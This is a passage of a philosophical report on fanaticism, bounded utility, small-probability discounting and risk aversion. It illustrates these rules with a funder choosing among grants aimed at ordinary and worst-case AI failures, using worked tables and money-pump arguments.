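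| People who suffer | Extra coin heads, W = 2 | Extra coin heads, W = 4 | Extra coin tails, W = 2 | Extra coin tails, W = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| X | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

The pattern continues for larger values of W. The two totals are the same in every state, so neither can be worse than the other.

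Wilkinson's archaeology argument has a similar flaw. It assumes that if an option would be no better than another whatever one learned, it is no better now. Russell proves that this assumption and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism, so they can't both be premises in an argument for it.

A fanatic can instead accept separability only for prospects with finitely many outcomes. This restricted version is consistent and still implies fanaticism. Russell doubts that anyone has a good reason to accept it without the full version, because the original thought about Egypt didn't depend on how many outcomes there are. However, the restricted version covers every choice whose possible outcomes a funder could list in full.

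Another of Russell's results shows how someone can be fanatical about harms alone. Suppose a person prefers one happy life for certain to a coin flip between none and two. Background Independence requires them to keep the same preference when a fixed number of miserable lives is added to every outcome. If they maximise expected utility, each additional miserable life must then count for more than the last. One such utility function is −2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of happy lives minus the number of miserable ones. It stays below zero however many happy lives there are, but ten miserable lives count as −1,024 and twenty as about −1 million. This person therefore limits the weight they give to tiny chances of great happiness, but not to tiny chances of great suffering.

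### The argument from Anteriority

Tarsney finds a different argument for fanaticism more compelling, though he eventually rejects it. The argument relies on Anteriority, the principle that two prospects are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of every kind of life.

Suppose a good future with 1,000 additional miserable people would be worse than some ordinary disaster. Suppose also that there are a million equally likely states, with a different group of 1,000 miserable people in each. Every outcome is worse than the disaster, so one should prefer a certainty of the disaster. If all the groups are moved into the first state, a billion people are miserable there and none of them exists in the other states. Each person still has a one-in-a-million chance of a miserable life, so by Anteriority the new prospect is exactly as bad as the old one. One should therefore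 prefer a certain ordinary disaster to a one-in-a-million chance of a billion miserable lives. With more states, the same reasoning works for any probability, however small.

The proof assumes that adding enough miserable lives can always make a good outcome worse than a given bad one. The matching proof for goods assumes that adding enough happy lives can always make a bad outcome better than a given good one. People who think no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds of suffering reject the second assumption but can keep the first, so for them the argument supports fanaticism only about harms. Those who think populations of different sizes are never comparable reject both assumptions.

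Anteriority also leads to a contradiction in infinite cases. The proof needs only one other principle about risk, which Tarsney calls Superdominance: if every possible outcome of one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, one should prefer it. Count a happy life as +1 and a miserable one as −1, and consider a prospect with groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more people:

| Total welfare | State 1 (probability 1/2) | State 2 (1/4) | State 3 (1/8) |
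|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Group of 2 | do not exist | +2 | −2 |
| Group of 4 | do not exist | do not exist | +4 |
| Sum | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The pattern continues forever, and the sum is always +1. Reversing every sign gives a second prospect whose sum is always −1, so by Superdominance one should prefer the first. But everybody has equal chances of happiness and misery in both prospects. For example, each person in the group of two has a 1/4 chance of happiness and a 1/4 chance of misery. By Anteriority, the two prospects are equally good.

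A fanatic could limit Anteriority to finite cases. Tarsney thinks the conflict instead forces a choice between judging prospects person by person and judging them by their overall outcomes, and he chooses overall outcomes. Anteriority requires a deep fact about which person in one possible world is the same as a person in another, and he doubts there is one.

Tarsney also gives a finite counterexample. In it, a black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build only one of two designs for an escape ship. Each design works only if a particular theory of physics is true, and the two theories are equally likely. The universe contains millions of other civilisations if the first design's theory is true, but humanity is probably alone if the second's is. Every individual has the same chances with either ship, but Tarsney thinks it reasonable to prefer the second design, because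 intelligent life then very probably survives somewhere whichever theory is true.

If he is right, Anteriority is false, but that alone doesn't defeat the argument for harms. The proof needs only the weaker claim that bringing all the victims together in one state is no improvement. Someone who especially dreads vast catastrophes would accept this, because to them a one-in-a-million chance of a billion victims is worse than 1,000 victims for certain. Only someone who prefers the rare catastrophe can escape the conclusion. That preference isn't unreasonable, since the rare catastrophe leaves a 999,999 in a million chance that none of these people suffers.

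### The costs of fanaticism

Most people object to fanaticism mainly because its conclusions seem absurd, such as having to accept a certain disaster to avoid a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of a much worse one. Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as when the rate was 1 in a million. In another, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than a completely safe one. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust a feeling that some chance is too small to matter, but they don't show that a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ deserves unlimited weight. Wilkinson also cites evidence that people greatly overestimate some small probabilities.

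Bradley Monton has argued that following expected value works well only over many repetitions, and each person lives only once. Wilkinson answers that many people make moral decisions, so together they take such gambles often enough for some to succeed. This answer is weaker for s-risks, because work on preventing the worst outcomes is not repeated in that way.

The more formal objection to fanaticism comes from the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. The expected winnings are infinite, although every possible prize is finite. Fanatics have to accept that there are similar gambles for harms, even if they don't follow expected value. Some harm must be so bad that a 1/2 chance of it is worse than 1 unit of harm for certain. Another must be so bad that a 1/4 chance of it is worse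 than the previous harm for certain, and the sequence continues with the probability halving each time. For someone who minimises expected harm, the harms could be 3, 13, 105 and 1,681 units for the first four steps.

Consider a gamble with a 1/2 chance of 3 units of harm, a 1/4 chance of 13, a 1/8 chance of 105 and so on. For a fanatic, this gamble is worse than every one of its possible outcomes. It is worse than a certain 13 units, for example, because the 1/8 chance of 105 is worse by itself and the other outcomes only add harm. The same reasoning applies to every number in the sequence, so a fanatic would be relieved to learn the result, whatever it was. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, this violates the very plausible principle that a prospect worse than every possible outcome of another must be worse than that other prospect. The gamble can't satisfy this principle because it would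 have to be worse than itself.

Tarsney uses such gambles to build a money pump, a series of choices that predictably leaves someone worse off than necessary. A version for harms needs three gambles:

| Units of harm | Probability 1/2 | Probability 1/4 | Probability 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 13 | 105 |
| Red | 13 | 105 | 1,681 |
| Blue | 105 | 1,681 | 53,793 |

A fanatic can take the red gamble now or wait for the result of the blue one. After seeing that result, they can keep it or exchange it for the green gamble, which nobody has played yet. Green has the best odds, followed by red and then blue. But a fanatic considers green worse than any definite harm, so they will keep the blue result, whatever it is. Foreseeing this, they take red because its odds are better than blue's. They could have had green's better odds by refusing red and then exchanging any blue result for green.

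A fanatic could avoid this by making a plan at the start and sticking to it, but Tarsney doubts that a past plan should override what a person now rationally prefers. He thinks fanatics do better to accept that, when there are infinitely many possibilities, even a perfectly rational person will sometimes end up with needlessly bad odds. Another reply is that physics limits how bad a harm can be, so nobody will face such a gamble. But if harm has a limit, then for some tiny probabilities no possible harm is bad enough to justify a large certain loss, and fanaticism no longer applies to those probabilities.

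If infinite harms are possible, fanatics face another difficulty, because they must treat any chance of one, however small, as worse than the certainty of any finite harm. Beckstead and Thomas call the corresponding attitude to goods "infinity obsession". Evidence that a finite harm was improbable enough could persuade a fanatic to stop worrying about it, but an infinite harm would have to be proved impossible.

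### Circular preferences

The obvious response, known as anti-fanaticism, is to give tiny probabilities only limited weight. Its narrow form covers only choices between a sure thing and a long shot, so Tarsney defines a general form that also covers small differences in probability. For harms, the general form means that one must always prefer some small increase in the probability of a catastrophe to some certain loss, such as twenty years of one happy life. The increase and the loss are fixed, however bad the catastrophe is.

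This general form leads to circular preferences. The following example has four equally likely states, a fixed loss of 1 unit of harm and a small probability of 1/4. Each step removes 1 unit of harm from every state, then adds 4 units to one of them.

| Units of harm | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After step 1 | 13 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| After step 2 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
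| After step 3 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| After step 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A general anti-fanatic prefers each row to the one before, because every step brings a guaranteed benefit and only a 1/4 chance of something worse. Yet the last row is the same as the first, so this chain of preferences leads the person to prefer the starting point to itself. The proof also works for thresholds much smaller than 1/4. With a threshold of one in a million, there are a million states, each step adds a million units of harm to one of them, and a million steps lead back to the start. In Tarsney's 2023 version, the harm added at each step is slightly larger. With four states, each step would add five units, and four steps would leave every state at 11.

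Tarsney compares this to an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose a million people face a million choices, each between giving one of them an extra year of life and giving everyone an extra minute. Always choosing the year, for a different person each time, gives everyone one extra year, while always choosing the minute gives everyone a million minutes, or almost two years. A small benefit to everyone can therefore be the better policy even if it seems trivial in any single choice. Similarly, a small cut in the probability of a catastrophe can seem trivial, although many such cuts add up to certainty.

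Anyone who keeps general anti-fanaticism has to accept circular preferences, deny that there is always a worse possible outcome, or deny that people should prefer a better outcome for certain to a worse one. Tarsney thinks circular preferences are the easiest of these to accept, partly because the circles can be very long. Someone who ignores differences in probability below 1 in 10¹⁵ can avoid any circle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, so that person would be very hard to exploit.

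A funder is unlikely to complete such a circle. In the standard example, worst-case work lowers the probability of a worst-case failure by 5 in a million. A circle would take 200,000 steps of that size, but twenty equally effective grants would remove the whole risk of 1 in 10,000. The proof shows that nobody can consistently ignore small differences in probability in every possible choice, but a funder could still accept it without caring about the small reductions from these twenty grants.

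### Which premise to give up

No position keeps every plausible principle.

| Position | What its supporters have to give up |
|---|---|
| Fanaticism | Full separability and the principle behind the archaeology argument, at least in infinite cases, and the idea that rational people never choose needlessly bad odds |
| Narrow anti-fanaticism | At least one trade in the chain, and Anteriority |
| General anti-fanaticism | The ban on circular preferences |
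| Accepting every trade but not the conclusion | Transitivity |
| Permissivism | Anteriority, and the requirement to rank every pair of options |

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism along with its drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas do not choose between recklessness and timidity, but they think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about harms. They also warn that people who are unsure which theory is right can't easily stay neutral, because if they weigh the theories by expected utility, any confidence in fanaticism will make them act like fanatics.

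Russell is neutral too. He finds that sweeping principles, such as full separability, tend to count against fanaticism, while restricted versions of the same principles support it. He also describes a way to keep full separability without fanaticism, which is to limit how much the suffering here and the suffering far away can each count, and then add the two. But then a change far away, however large, could not always make up for a change here. He thinks every consistent view is strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them.

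Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* defends the common-sense view that tiny probabilities should not dominate decisions. He argues that some arguments for fanaticism work only against the less plausible moderate views, and that fanatics face the remaining problems too. Separability supports his second claim, because if only the number of victims matters, nobody who accepts stochastic dominance can fully accept separability.

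Tarsney holds that fanaticism and general anti-fanaticism are both irrational, but that rationality permits a wide range of attitudes between them. A person may set a limit, at any level, on how much weight extreme harms get. They may also have no settled preference between a certain ordinary disaster and a tiny chance of something far worse. The money pump is an argument against fanatical preferences. It would show that everyone must have narrow anti-fanatical preferences only if people had to rank every pair of options, and Tarsney thinks they don't have to.

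Leaving options unranked can lead people to accept a worse outcome than one they turned down. Suppose someone does not rank an ordinary disaster against a small chance of a catastrophe. They could turn down the disaster in favour of the gamble, then exchange the gamble for the same disaster with one more victim. Neither step goes against their preferences, but together they add a victim for no benefit. To prevent this, Tarsney proposes that people who turn down the original disaster must intend not to accept a strictly worse version of it later, so their past choices gradually fill the gaps in their preferences.

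Permissivism allows people to come closer to fanaticism than to general anti-fanaticism. For any finite list of options with finite expected values, some permitted preferences rank the options exactly by expected value, because the limit on extreme harms can be as high as one likes. No permitted preferences match general anti-fanaticism, even on the four different options in the circle. In the standard example, a funder may therefore follow expected value and pay for worst-case work, or set a low limit on extreme harms and choose another grant. Neither choice is irrational in itself, although Tarsney argues that uncertainty about the rest of the world often removes this freedom in practice.

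## Rules that limit the weight of the worst tail

A funder can limit the influence of extreme harms with two kinds of rule. Bounded utility caps how much any harm can count, however severe it is. Small-probability discounting ignores outcomes, or parts of the distribution, whose probability is below a threshold, and puts no cap on the remaining harms. The funder has to choose the cap or the threshold, and in the standard example that choice can move worst-case work from first place to last.

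### Capping the harm that counts

The simplest version of bounded utility is a hard cap, under which any harm above a level C counts as C. In the standard example, a cap between 1 and 1,000,000 affects only the worst-case failure. The grants then avert these amounts of counted harm:

prevention: 0.01 × (0.0999 + 0.0001 × C)

ordinary softening: 0.02 × 0.0999

worst-case work: 0.05 × 0.0001 × (C − 1)

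The next table gives the results in thousandths of a unit.

| Cap (C) | Prevention | Ordinary softening | Worst-case work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 300 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 (no effect) | 1,001 | 2.0 | 5,000 |

Worst-case work overtakes prevention at a cap of about 251 and overtakes ordinary softening at about 401. Prevention overtakes ordinary softening only at about 999. Two funders who agree on every fact about AI could therefore choose different grants, with one funding ordinary softening because its cap is 300 and the other funding worst-case work because its cap is 500.

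Any particular cap is hard to justify. Physics may limit how much suffering is possible, but that limit is probably far above the caps that change the order of the grants. Someone could instead hold that additional suffering matters less as the total grows. Beckstead and Thomas see little reason to accept this view, since utilitarians think that each additional victim matters equally, and some other philosophers think that suffering within one life becomes more urgent as it increases.

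A funder can test a cap by considering the trade it implies. With a cap of C, an ordinary failure that is sure to happen is as bad as a 1 in C chance of the worst imaginable future. To rank ordinary softening above worst-case work, the funder must prefer a 1 in 401 chance of that future to the certainty of an ordinary failure. Suppose again that an ordinary failure makes 10 million people miserable for a year. A cap of 401 then limits the weight of any future to about 4 billion person-years of misery, as much as half of humanity would suffer in one year. Under that cap, a thousand years of misery for those people would count no more than one year.

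Few people would accept that, and a more believable cap would probably leave the standard example unchanged. Tarsney considers a hard cap at a trillion people living long, miserable lives, though he doesn't find even that plausible. If a long life is 70 years, harm at this cap would be 7 million times as bad as the ordinary failure, so the worst-case failure would still count in full.

The main arguments for bounded utility imply that utility has some limit, but not what that limit is. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utilities to be bounded. One of these axioms, Continuity, implies that even a terrible prospect becomes an acceptable risk if its probability is small enough. If harms could count without limit, there could be a gamble with infinite expected harm, like the St. Petersburg game in reverse. Even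 a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of facing it would then be worse than any finite loss, which Continuity rules out.

The game theorist Robert Aumann, whom Tarsney quotes, gave a more intuitive argument for an upper limit on utility. Without one, some prize would be so good that a person should give up a long, happy and useful life for a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of winning it, and die if they lost. Aumann found this very hard to accept. A similar argument would support a limit on harm, but a limit of 10⁹⁹ ordinary failures would be low enough to avoid Aumann's problem while still being far too high to affect the three grants.

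### Smooth limits

Under a hard cap, harm beyond the cap doesn't matter at all. A funder would have no reason to prefer a certain million units of harm to a certain trillion if both were above the cap, although one outcome is plainly better. A smooth limit avoids this. For example, a harm of H could count as

B × H / (B + H),

which always rises with H but never reaches B.

With a B of 400, a harm of 1 counts as almost 1, a million counts as 399.84, and a trillion counts as almost 400. The trillion is worse than the million by only 0.16, less than a fifth of an ordinary failure. In practice, the smooth limit therefore differs little from a hard cap. In the standard example, worst-case work overtakes ordinary softening when B is about 399, almost the same value as under a hard cap.

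Tiny changes in probability can still decide a choice under a smooth limit. Suppose that every future contains either 1 or 1,000,000 units of harm. One grant removes 1 unit of harm for certain, while another lowers the chance of the larger harm by 1 in 10,000. With a B of 400, the second grant is worth about 0.04. If the larger harm is very unlikely, the first grant is worth about 1 and is the better choice. But if the larger harm has a probability of 99%, the first grant is worth only about 0.01, because removing 1 unit from a million hardly counts, and the second grant is better. Tarsney concludes that this common kind of bounded utility is not anti-fanatical in general, even though it stops a tiny chance of catastrophe from outweighing every certain loss.

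Beckstead and Thomas describe a stranger long shot. The people of a utopia have good evidence that their ancestors also lived well, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was good, the world is already close to the upper limit of utility, and helping everyone alive would add very little. So they might do better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true. A lower limit has a similar effect. With a B of 400, removing 1 unit of harm from a world that contains a million units counts as 0.00000016. A one-in-a-million chance of removing 1 unit from a world with no other harm counts about six times as much.

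### Gambling among terrible outcomes

A lower limit on utility also makes people risk-seeking about very bad outcomes. With a B of 400, a certain million units of harm counts as almost 400, while a coin flip between no harm and a trillion units counts as about 200. Because a trillion units counts as barely worse than a million, the funder should prefer the coin flip for its even chance of no harm, although its expected harm is 500,000 times as high.

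Beckstead and Thomas give an example in which a small pleasure tips the balance:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ people suffer for a year | One person has an enjoyable day |
| B | 10⁸⁰ people suffer for a year | One person has two enjoyable days |

If the suffering of 10¹⁰ people is already close enough to the lower limit, B is better, because the extra enjoyable day counts for more than all the extra suffering.

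A defender of the limit on utility can reply that the suffering of 10⁸⁰ people really is vastly worse, and that the limit only describes a reasonable attitude to risk. Beckstead and Thomas find the resulting choice almost as implausible under this interpretation.

If human extinction is already close to the lower limit, any extra harm from an s-risk hardly counts. An AI risk funder who expects extinction should then favour almost any plan that might prevent it, even one much more likely to produce a near miss full of suffering. Worst-case work is meant to prevent that kind of outcome.

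A limit on total harm can also conflict with the interests of everyone affected. Suppose a million people are at risk, and a rule counts each victim as 1 unit of harm, up to a cap of 1,000. Under one policy, 1,000 people chosen at random will suffer. Under another, there is a 10% chance that all million will suffer. The expected counted harm is 1,000 under the first policy and 100 under the second, so the rule favours the second, even though it raises each person's risk from 0.1% to 10%. Kosonen shows that bounded utility generally leads to conflicts like this if the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare.

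Limiting only how much good outcomes count would avoid the gambling among terrible outcomes, but it would not reduce the weight of the worst tail. In the standard example the best outcome is no harm, so this limit changes nothing, and worst-case work still averts 5 units. A funder who wants bounded utility to reduce the influence of s-risks has to limit how much harms count and accept the consequences, including that gambling.

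### Ignoring improbable outcomes

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities in 1714, and Kosonen reports several thresholds suggested since. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men aged 47 and 37. Bradley Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of getting tails 50 times in a row. Monton thinks people must ignore probabilities below their threshold, while the philosopher Nicholas Smith thinks they are allowed to.

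In the simplest version, the funder removes every outcome whose probability is below the threshold and rescales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. A threshold of 1 in 1,000 removes the worst-case failure in the standard example, so worst-case work has no value and ordinary softening comes first. With Condorcet's or Monton's lower threshold, the failure counts in full and worst-case work comes first.

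Under Buffon's threshold, the funder would bizarrely treat either grant here as if it removed the entire worst-case risk. The worst-case failure has a probability of exactly 1 in 10,000, just high enough to count. Prevention lowers this to 0.99 in 10,000 and worst-case work lowers it to 0.95 in 10,000. Both are below the threshold, so the funder would value either reduction at about 100 units. Prevention would rank slightly ahead because it also makes ordinary failures rarer.

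In reply to doubts about where to put the threshold, Monton says that it is subjective, within reason. Kosonen finds this acceptable for a person's own preferences but less so in ethics, where people want to know which option is better. A foundation's money affects many people who might have chosen different thresholds.

The results also depend on how the funder divides the outcomes. The ordinary failure has a probability of 9.99%, but it could be divided into 200 death tolls with a probability of about 0.05% each. With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the funder would ignore all 200, and none of the three grants would have any value. One response is to treat outcomes as different only if the funder prefers one to another. That prevents arbitrary divisions, but a funder who cares about every death would still prefer the lower of any two death tolls, so the 200 outcomes would remain separate.

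Kosonen considers lowering the threshold until at least some outcomes count. This fails when every outcome has a probability of zero, as when a dart could land on any of infinitely many points, each with a different payoff. The same problem arises with disasters, because the severity distributions that researchers fit to them are continuous and so give any exact level of harm a probability of zero.

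Ignoring outcomes can even make an option look worse when one of its payoffs improves. In one of Kosonen's examples, the threshold is 3% and the only difference between two gambles is that B pays $100 in a case where A pays $10:

| | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The chance of $100 is below the threshold for both gambles, so the rule removes it. A's expected value is then 0.50/0.99 × $10, or about $5.05, and B's is 0.49/0.98 × $10, or $5.00. The rule ranks A above B, although B never pays less and sometimes pays more. Using the improbable outcomes to break ties does not help, because the two expected values are not tied.

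### Ignoring improbable states

Another version ignores improbable states of the world rather than improbable outcomes. In the comparison above, it removes the same two 1% states from both gambles. The gambles are then tied, and the ignored states can break the tie in favour of B.

In the standard example, this version can reverse the ranking even if the threshold stays the same. Worst-case work makes a difference only in states where the grant prevents a worst-case failure. Those states have a total probability of 5 in a million. Condorcet's threshold is about 7 in a million, so a funder who ignores improbable states would give worst-case work no value except as a tiebreaker. With the same threshold, a funder who ignores improbable outcomes would value it at 5 units.

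But ignoring states can produce circular preferences. Kosonen describes a machine that picks a number from 1 to 100, with a threshold of 2%:

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When the choice is between A and B, numbers 1 and 2 have the same payoffs, so they form a single state with a probability of 2%. The rule counts that state, and A's expected value of $20 beats B's $10. Between B and C, number 1 is a separate state with a probability of 1%, so the rule ignores it and B's $10 beats C's $1. Between C and A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states and the rule ignores both, so C's $1 beats A's $0. Someone who follows this rule prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

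Comparing all three options at once removes the cycle, because the rule then ignores numbers 1 and 2 for every option and B wins. But adding C to the list now reverses the choice between A and B. A funder using this rule might switch its preference between two grants because a third group had applied.

### Cutting off the tails

Tail discounting avoids these problems. The funder ranks all of an option's outcomes from worst to best and discounts a fixed amount of probability at each end, however many outcomes share that probability. The funder can either trim the outcomes in these tails, which removes them, or round them, which replaces them with the most extreme remaining outcome at the same end. Beckstead and Thomas suggest using the discounted tails to break ties, so that an option that is better only in its tails still ranks higher.

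In the standard example, rounding off the worst 1 in 1,000 turns every worst-case failure into an ordinary one, so worst-case work has value only as a tiebreaker. But rounding off only the worst 1 in 100,000 changes nothing, because the other 9 in 100,000 are still worst-case failures. Worst-case work then keeps its full value of 5 units, even though it changes probabilities by only 5 in a million, half the threshold. Tail discounting ignores outcomes at the far end of the distribution, but it still counts small changes in the probability of the outcomes that remain.

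Trimming and rounding can give very different results when the threshold is close to the probability of the worst-case failure. Suppose the funder's threshold is 97 in a million, and the worst-case grant lowers the probability of a worst-case failure from 100 in a million to 95 in a million. Trimming ignores the worst 97 in a million futures, so worst-case failures count in only 3 in a million futures without the grant and in none with it. The grant is therefore worth 3 units. Rounding counts worst-case failures in full without the grant, because their probability is above the threshold, and ignores them with it, so the grant is worth about 100 units.

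Beckstead and Thomas find the rule's behaviour near the threshold untenable. A chance just below the threshold that 10⁸⁰ people will suffer for a year could count as no worse than a very slightly higher chance that one person will suffer for an hour. The threshold also can't separate reasonable long shots from unreasonable ones, wherever it is set. If someone objects to acting on a chance of 10 in a million, acting on a chance of 11 in a million is hardly less objectionable. They suggest that a vague threshold might lessen this second problem, since the line between reasonable and unreasonable long shots is vague too. But a funder couldn't use a vague threshold to decide what to do about a probability inside the vague range.

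### Paying to avoid one's own precautions

Kosonen thinks money pumps may be the hardest problem for every kind of small-probability discounting. They arise because a risk's probability can be high enough to count at one time and too low at another.

Suppose a funder trims the worst 1 in 1,000 outcomes, and there is a 1% chance that a warning sign will appear next year. If it does, there will be a 1% chance of a worst-case failure, which the funder can prevent for 1 unit. The funder would then pay, because a 1% risk is well above the threshold.

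Today, the chance that the warning appears and the failure follows is only 1 in 10,000, so the funder ignores it. The funder still counts the roughly 1% chance of paying 1 unit, which comes to about 0.009 units after trimming. It would therefore pay 0.005 units now to make the later payment impossible, which would prevent it from taking a precaution that it will want. It could have avoided the later payment for free by refusing to make it when the time came.

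Smith and Monton answer some objections of this kind by saying that people should judge similar choices together. Kosonen replies that this doesn't help with the money pump that exploits the mixing of gambles, which is the kind in this example. Another option is to adopt a plan and stick to it, which here would mean doing nothing after the warning, even though the chance of a worst-case failure has risen to 1% and prevention would cost only 1 unit. Fanatics are also open to money pumps, so being open to them is not by itself a reason to prefer fanaticism. But the money pumps against fanatics involve gambles with infinitely many outcomes, while this one requires only an early warning.

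### Comparing positions in the distribution

Quantile discounting goes further than tail discounting because it ignores small differences anywhere in the distribution. Tarsney presents it as the most natural form of general anti-fanaticism, though he does not endorse it. Let Q(p) be the outcome at position p when an option's possible outcomes run from worst (p near 0) to best (p near 1). Option A is preferable to option B if

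length of {p : Q_B(p) is better than Q_A(p)} ≤ t, and

length of {p : Q_A(p) is better than Q_B(p)} ≥ t′,

where t is the small range that the rule ignores, and t′ is how much of the distribution A must improve.

For the standard example, imagine a million equally likely futures under each grant, in order from best to worst:

| Number of futures | Harm with ordinary softening | Harm with worst-case work |
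|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 99,900 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 5 | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 95 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Ordinary softening is better at 99,900 positions and worst-case work is better at only 5. If t is 1 in 100,000, or 10 positions in a million, and t′ is no more than 9.99%, the funder must choose ordinary softening, however much better worst-case work is at those 5 positions. Under tail discounting with the same threshold, the funder would choose worst-case work.

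The rule doesn't rank prevention against ordinary softening, since each is better at far more than 10 positions in a million. If the funder then compares expected values, prevention wins by 1.0 to 0.002. Nearly all of that advantage comes from a single position in a million, where prevention replaces a worst-case failure with an ordinary one. This is a smaller change than the one the funder has just ignored under the rule. Tarsney suggests leaving part of the distribution out of the expected value calculation as well. If the funder leaves out that position, ordinary softening wins.

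The answer also depends on how many grants the funder considers at once. A funder who judges equally effective worst-case grants one at a time would reject each one, but three together would shift 15 positions in a million, which exceeds the threshold. Quantile discounting also leads to circular preferences, as does any form of general anti-fanaticism.

### Risks that many people add to

Ignoring small probabilities is most dangerous when many people do it. Suppose 10,000 developers each release an AI system with an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If every developer ignored probabilities below 1 in 100,000, each would ignore the risk from its own system, but the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 4.9%.

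In a similar example from Kosonen, an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, and many separate defence systems each have a tiny chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody tries, although enough attempts together would almost certainly succeed.

The natural reply is that the operators should consider whether they have a good chance together, rather than individually. Kosonen objects that each operator's duty would then depend on what other people can do, even distant people the operator can't influence. An operator alone on a planet would have no reason to try, but would have one if many other operators lived there. This conflicts with the idea, which many fanatics also rely on, that distant events should not affect a choice.

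The collective approach is still reasonable for a funder, because funders act together and can see what others fund. If they judge all worst-case work together, the relevant probability in the standard example is closer to 1 in 10,000 than to 5 in a million. That is above Condorcet's threshold but below a threshold of 1 in 1,000.

### Ignoring outlandish possibilities

Some philosophers have tried to explain, without setting a numerical threshold for each outcome's probability, why people dismiss Pascal's mugger. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares the mugger with a warlord who is withholding medicine from millions of children. In return for some pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in a week's time. Even if both offers have the same expected value, many people would pay the warlord but not the mugger. Snow in Los Angeles is very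 unlikely, but unlike the mugger's interdimensional magic, it fits our understanding of the world.

Kaczmarek therefore proposes that people may ignore outlandish possibilities, however good or bad they would be. An earlier version of the proposal judges how outlandish an event is by how much a person would have to change their picture of the world if it happened. This test could excuse ignoring a real danger, because physicists are divided between theories that would each make the other look absurd. If a device in someone's garage would destroy the world according to one respectable theory and do nothing according to another, its owner shouldn't ignore the danger. In the final version, an event is outlandish only if the person has very little total confidence in the theories under which it could happen.

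On this view, a probability of 1 in 10,000 could deserve full weight or none, depending on where it comes from. If the funder already takes seriously the possibility that AI systems can suffer and that rival systems might carry out threats, a worst-case failure could be like snow in Los Angeles, an improbable event in a familiar world, and get full weight. If the estimate comes entirely from a speculative theory that the funder gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true, the funder may ignore it. But someone still has to decide how much confidence a theory needs before it counts, so the proposal still relies on a threshold, applied to theories instead of outcomes.

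Kosonen discusses another proposal: set aside whatever you know won't happen before calculating expected utility. This also leads to a money pump. Suppose you know that a lottery ticket requiring seven correct numbers will lose, but don't know this about a ticket that pays a smaller prize for five. You would prefer the second ticket. If you learned that you had guessed at least five numbers correctly, you would no longer know that the seven-number ticket would lose, and you might want to swap. Expecting this, you would pay now to prevent the swap, although you could keep your ticket for free by refusing the swap later.

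## Risk-averse rules and the two directions in which they push

Risk aversion can be a reason to guard against the worst AI failures, but also a reason to avoid grants that will almost certainly achieve nothing. In Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, a series on alternatives to expected value, one kind of risk aversion strengthens the case for helping insects, which may not be able to suffer, and two other kinds weaken it. Funders with different kinds of risk aversion disagree about work on the worst AI outcomes in much the same way.

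Outcome risk aversion gives extra weight to the worst ways the world could turn out. Difference-making risk aversion gives extra weight to the chance that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm. In the standard example, outcome risk aversion usually still ranks worst-case work first, while difference-making risk aversion can move ordinary softening from last to first.

### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

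The simplest form of outcome risk aversion gives a harm a weight that rises faster than its size. Suppose a harm of H counts as H^1.5. Doubling a harm then makes it count almost three times as much, and the worst-case failure counts as 10⁹ instead of 10⁶. Prevention averts about 1,000 units of weighted harm, ordinary softening 0.003 and worst-case work 5,000. Worst-case work is still five times as good as prevention, but it goes from being about 2,500 times as good as ordinary softening to about 1.7 million times as good.

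This rule makes the problem of tiny probabilities worse. Making the worst-case failure a tenth as likely and ten times as harmful roughly triples the value of worst-case work instead of leaving it unchanged. The rule can also turn a finite expectation into an infinite one. If severity has a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of α, counted harm has an exponent of α/1.5. When α is 1.16, expected harm is finite, but counted harm has an exponent of 0.77, which makes its expectation infinite, as in the dismal theorem.

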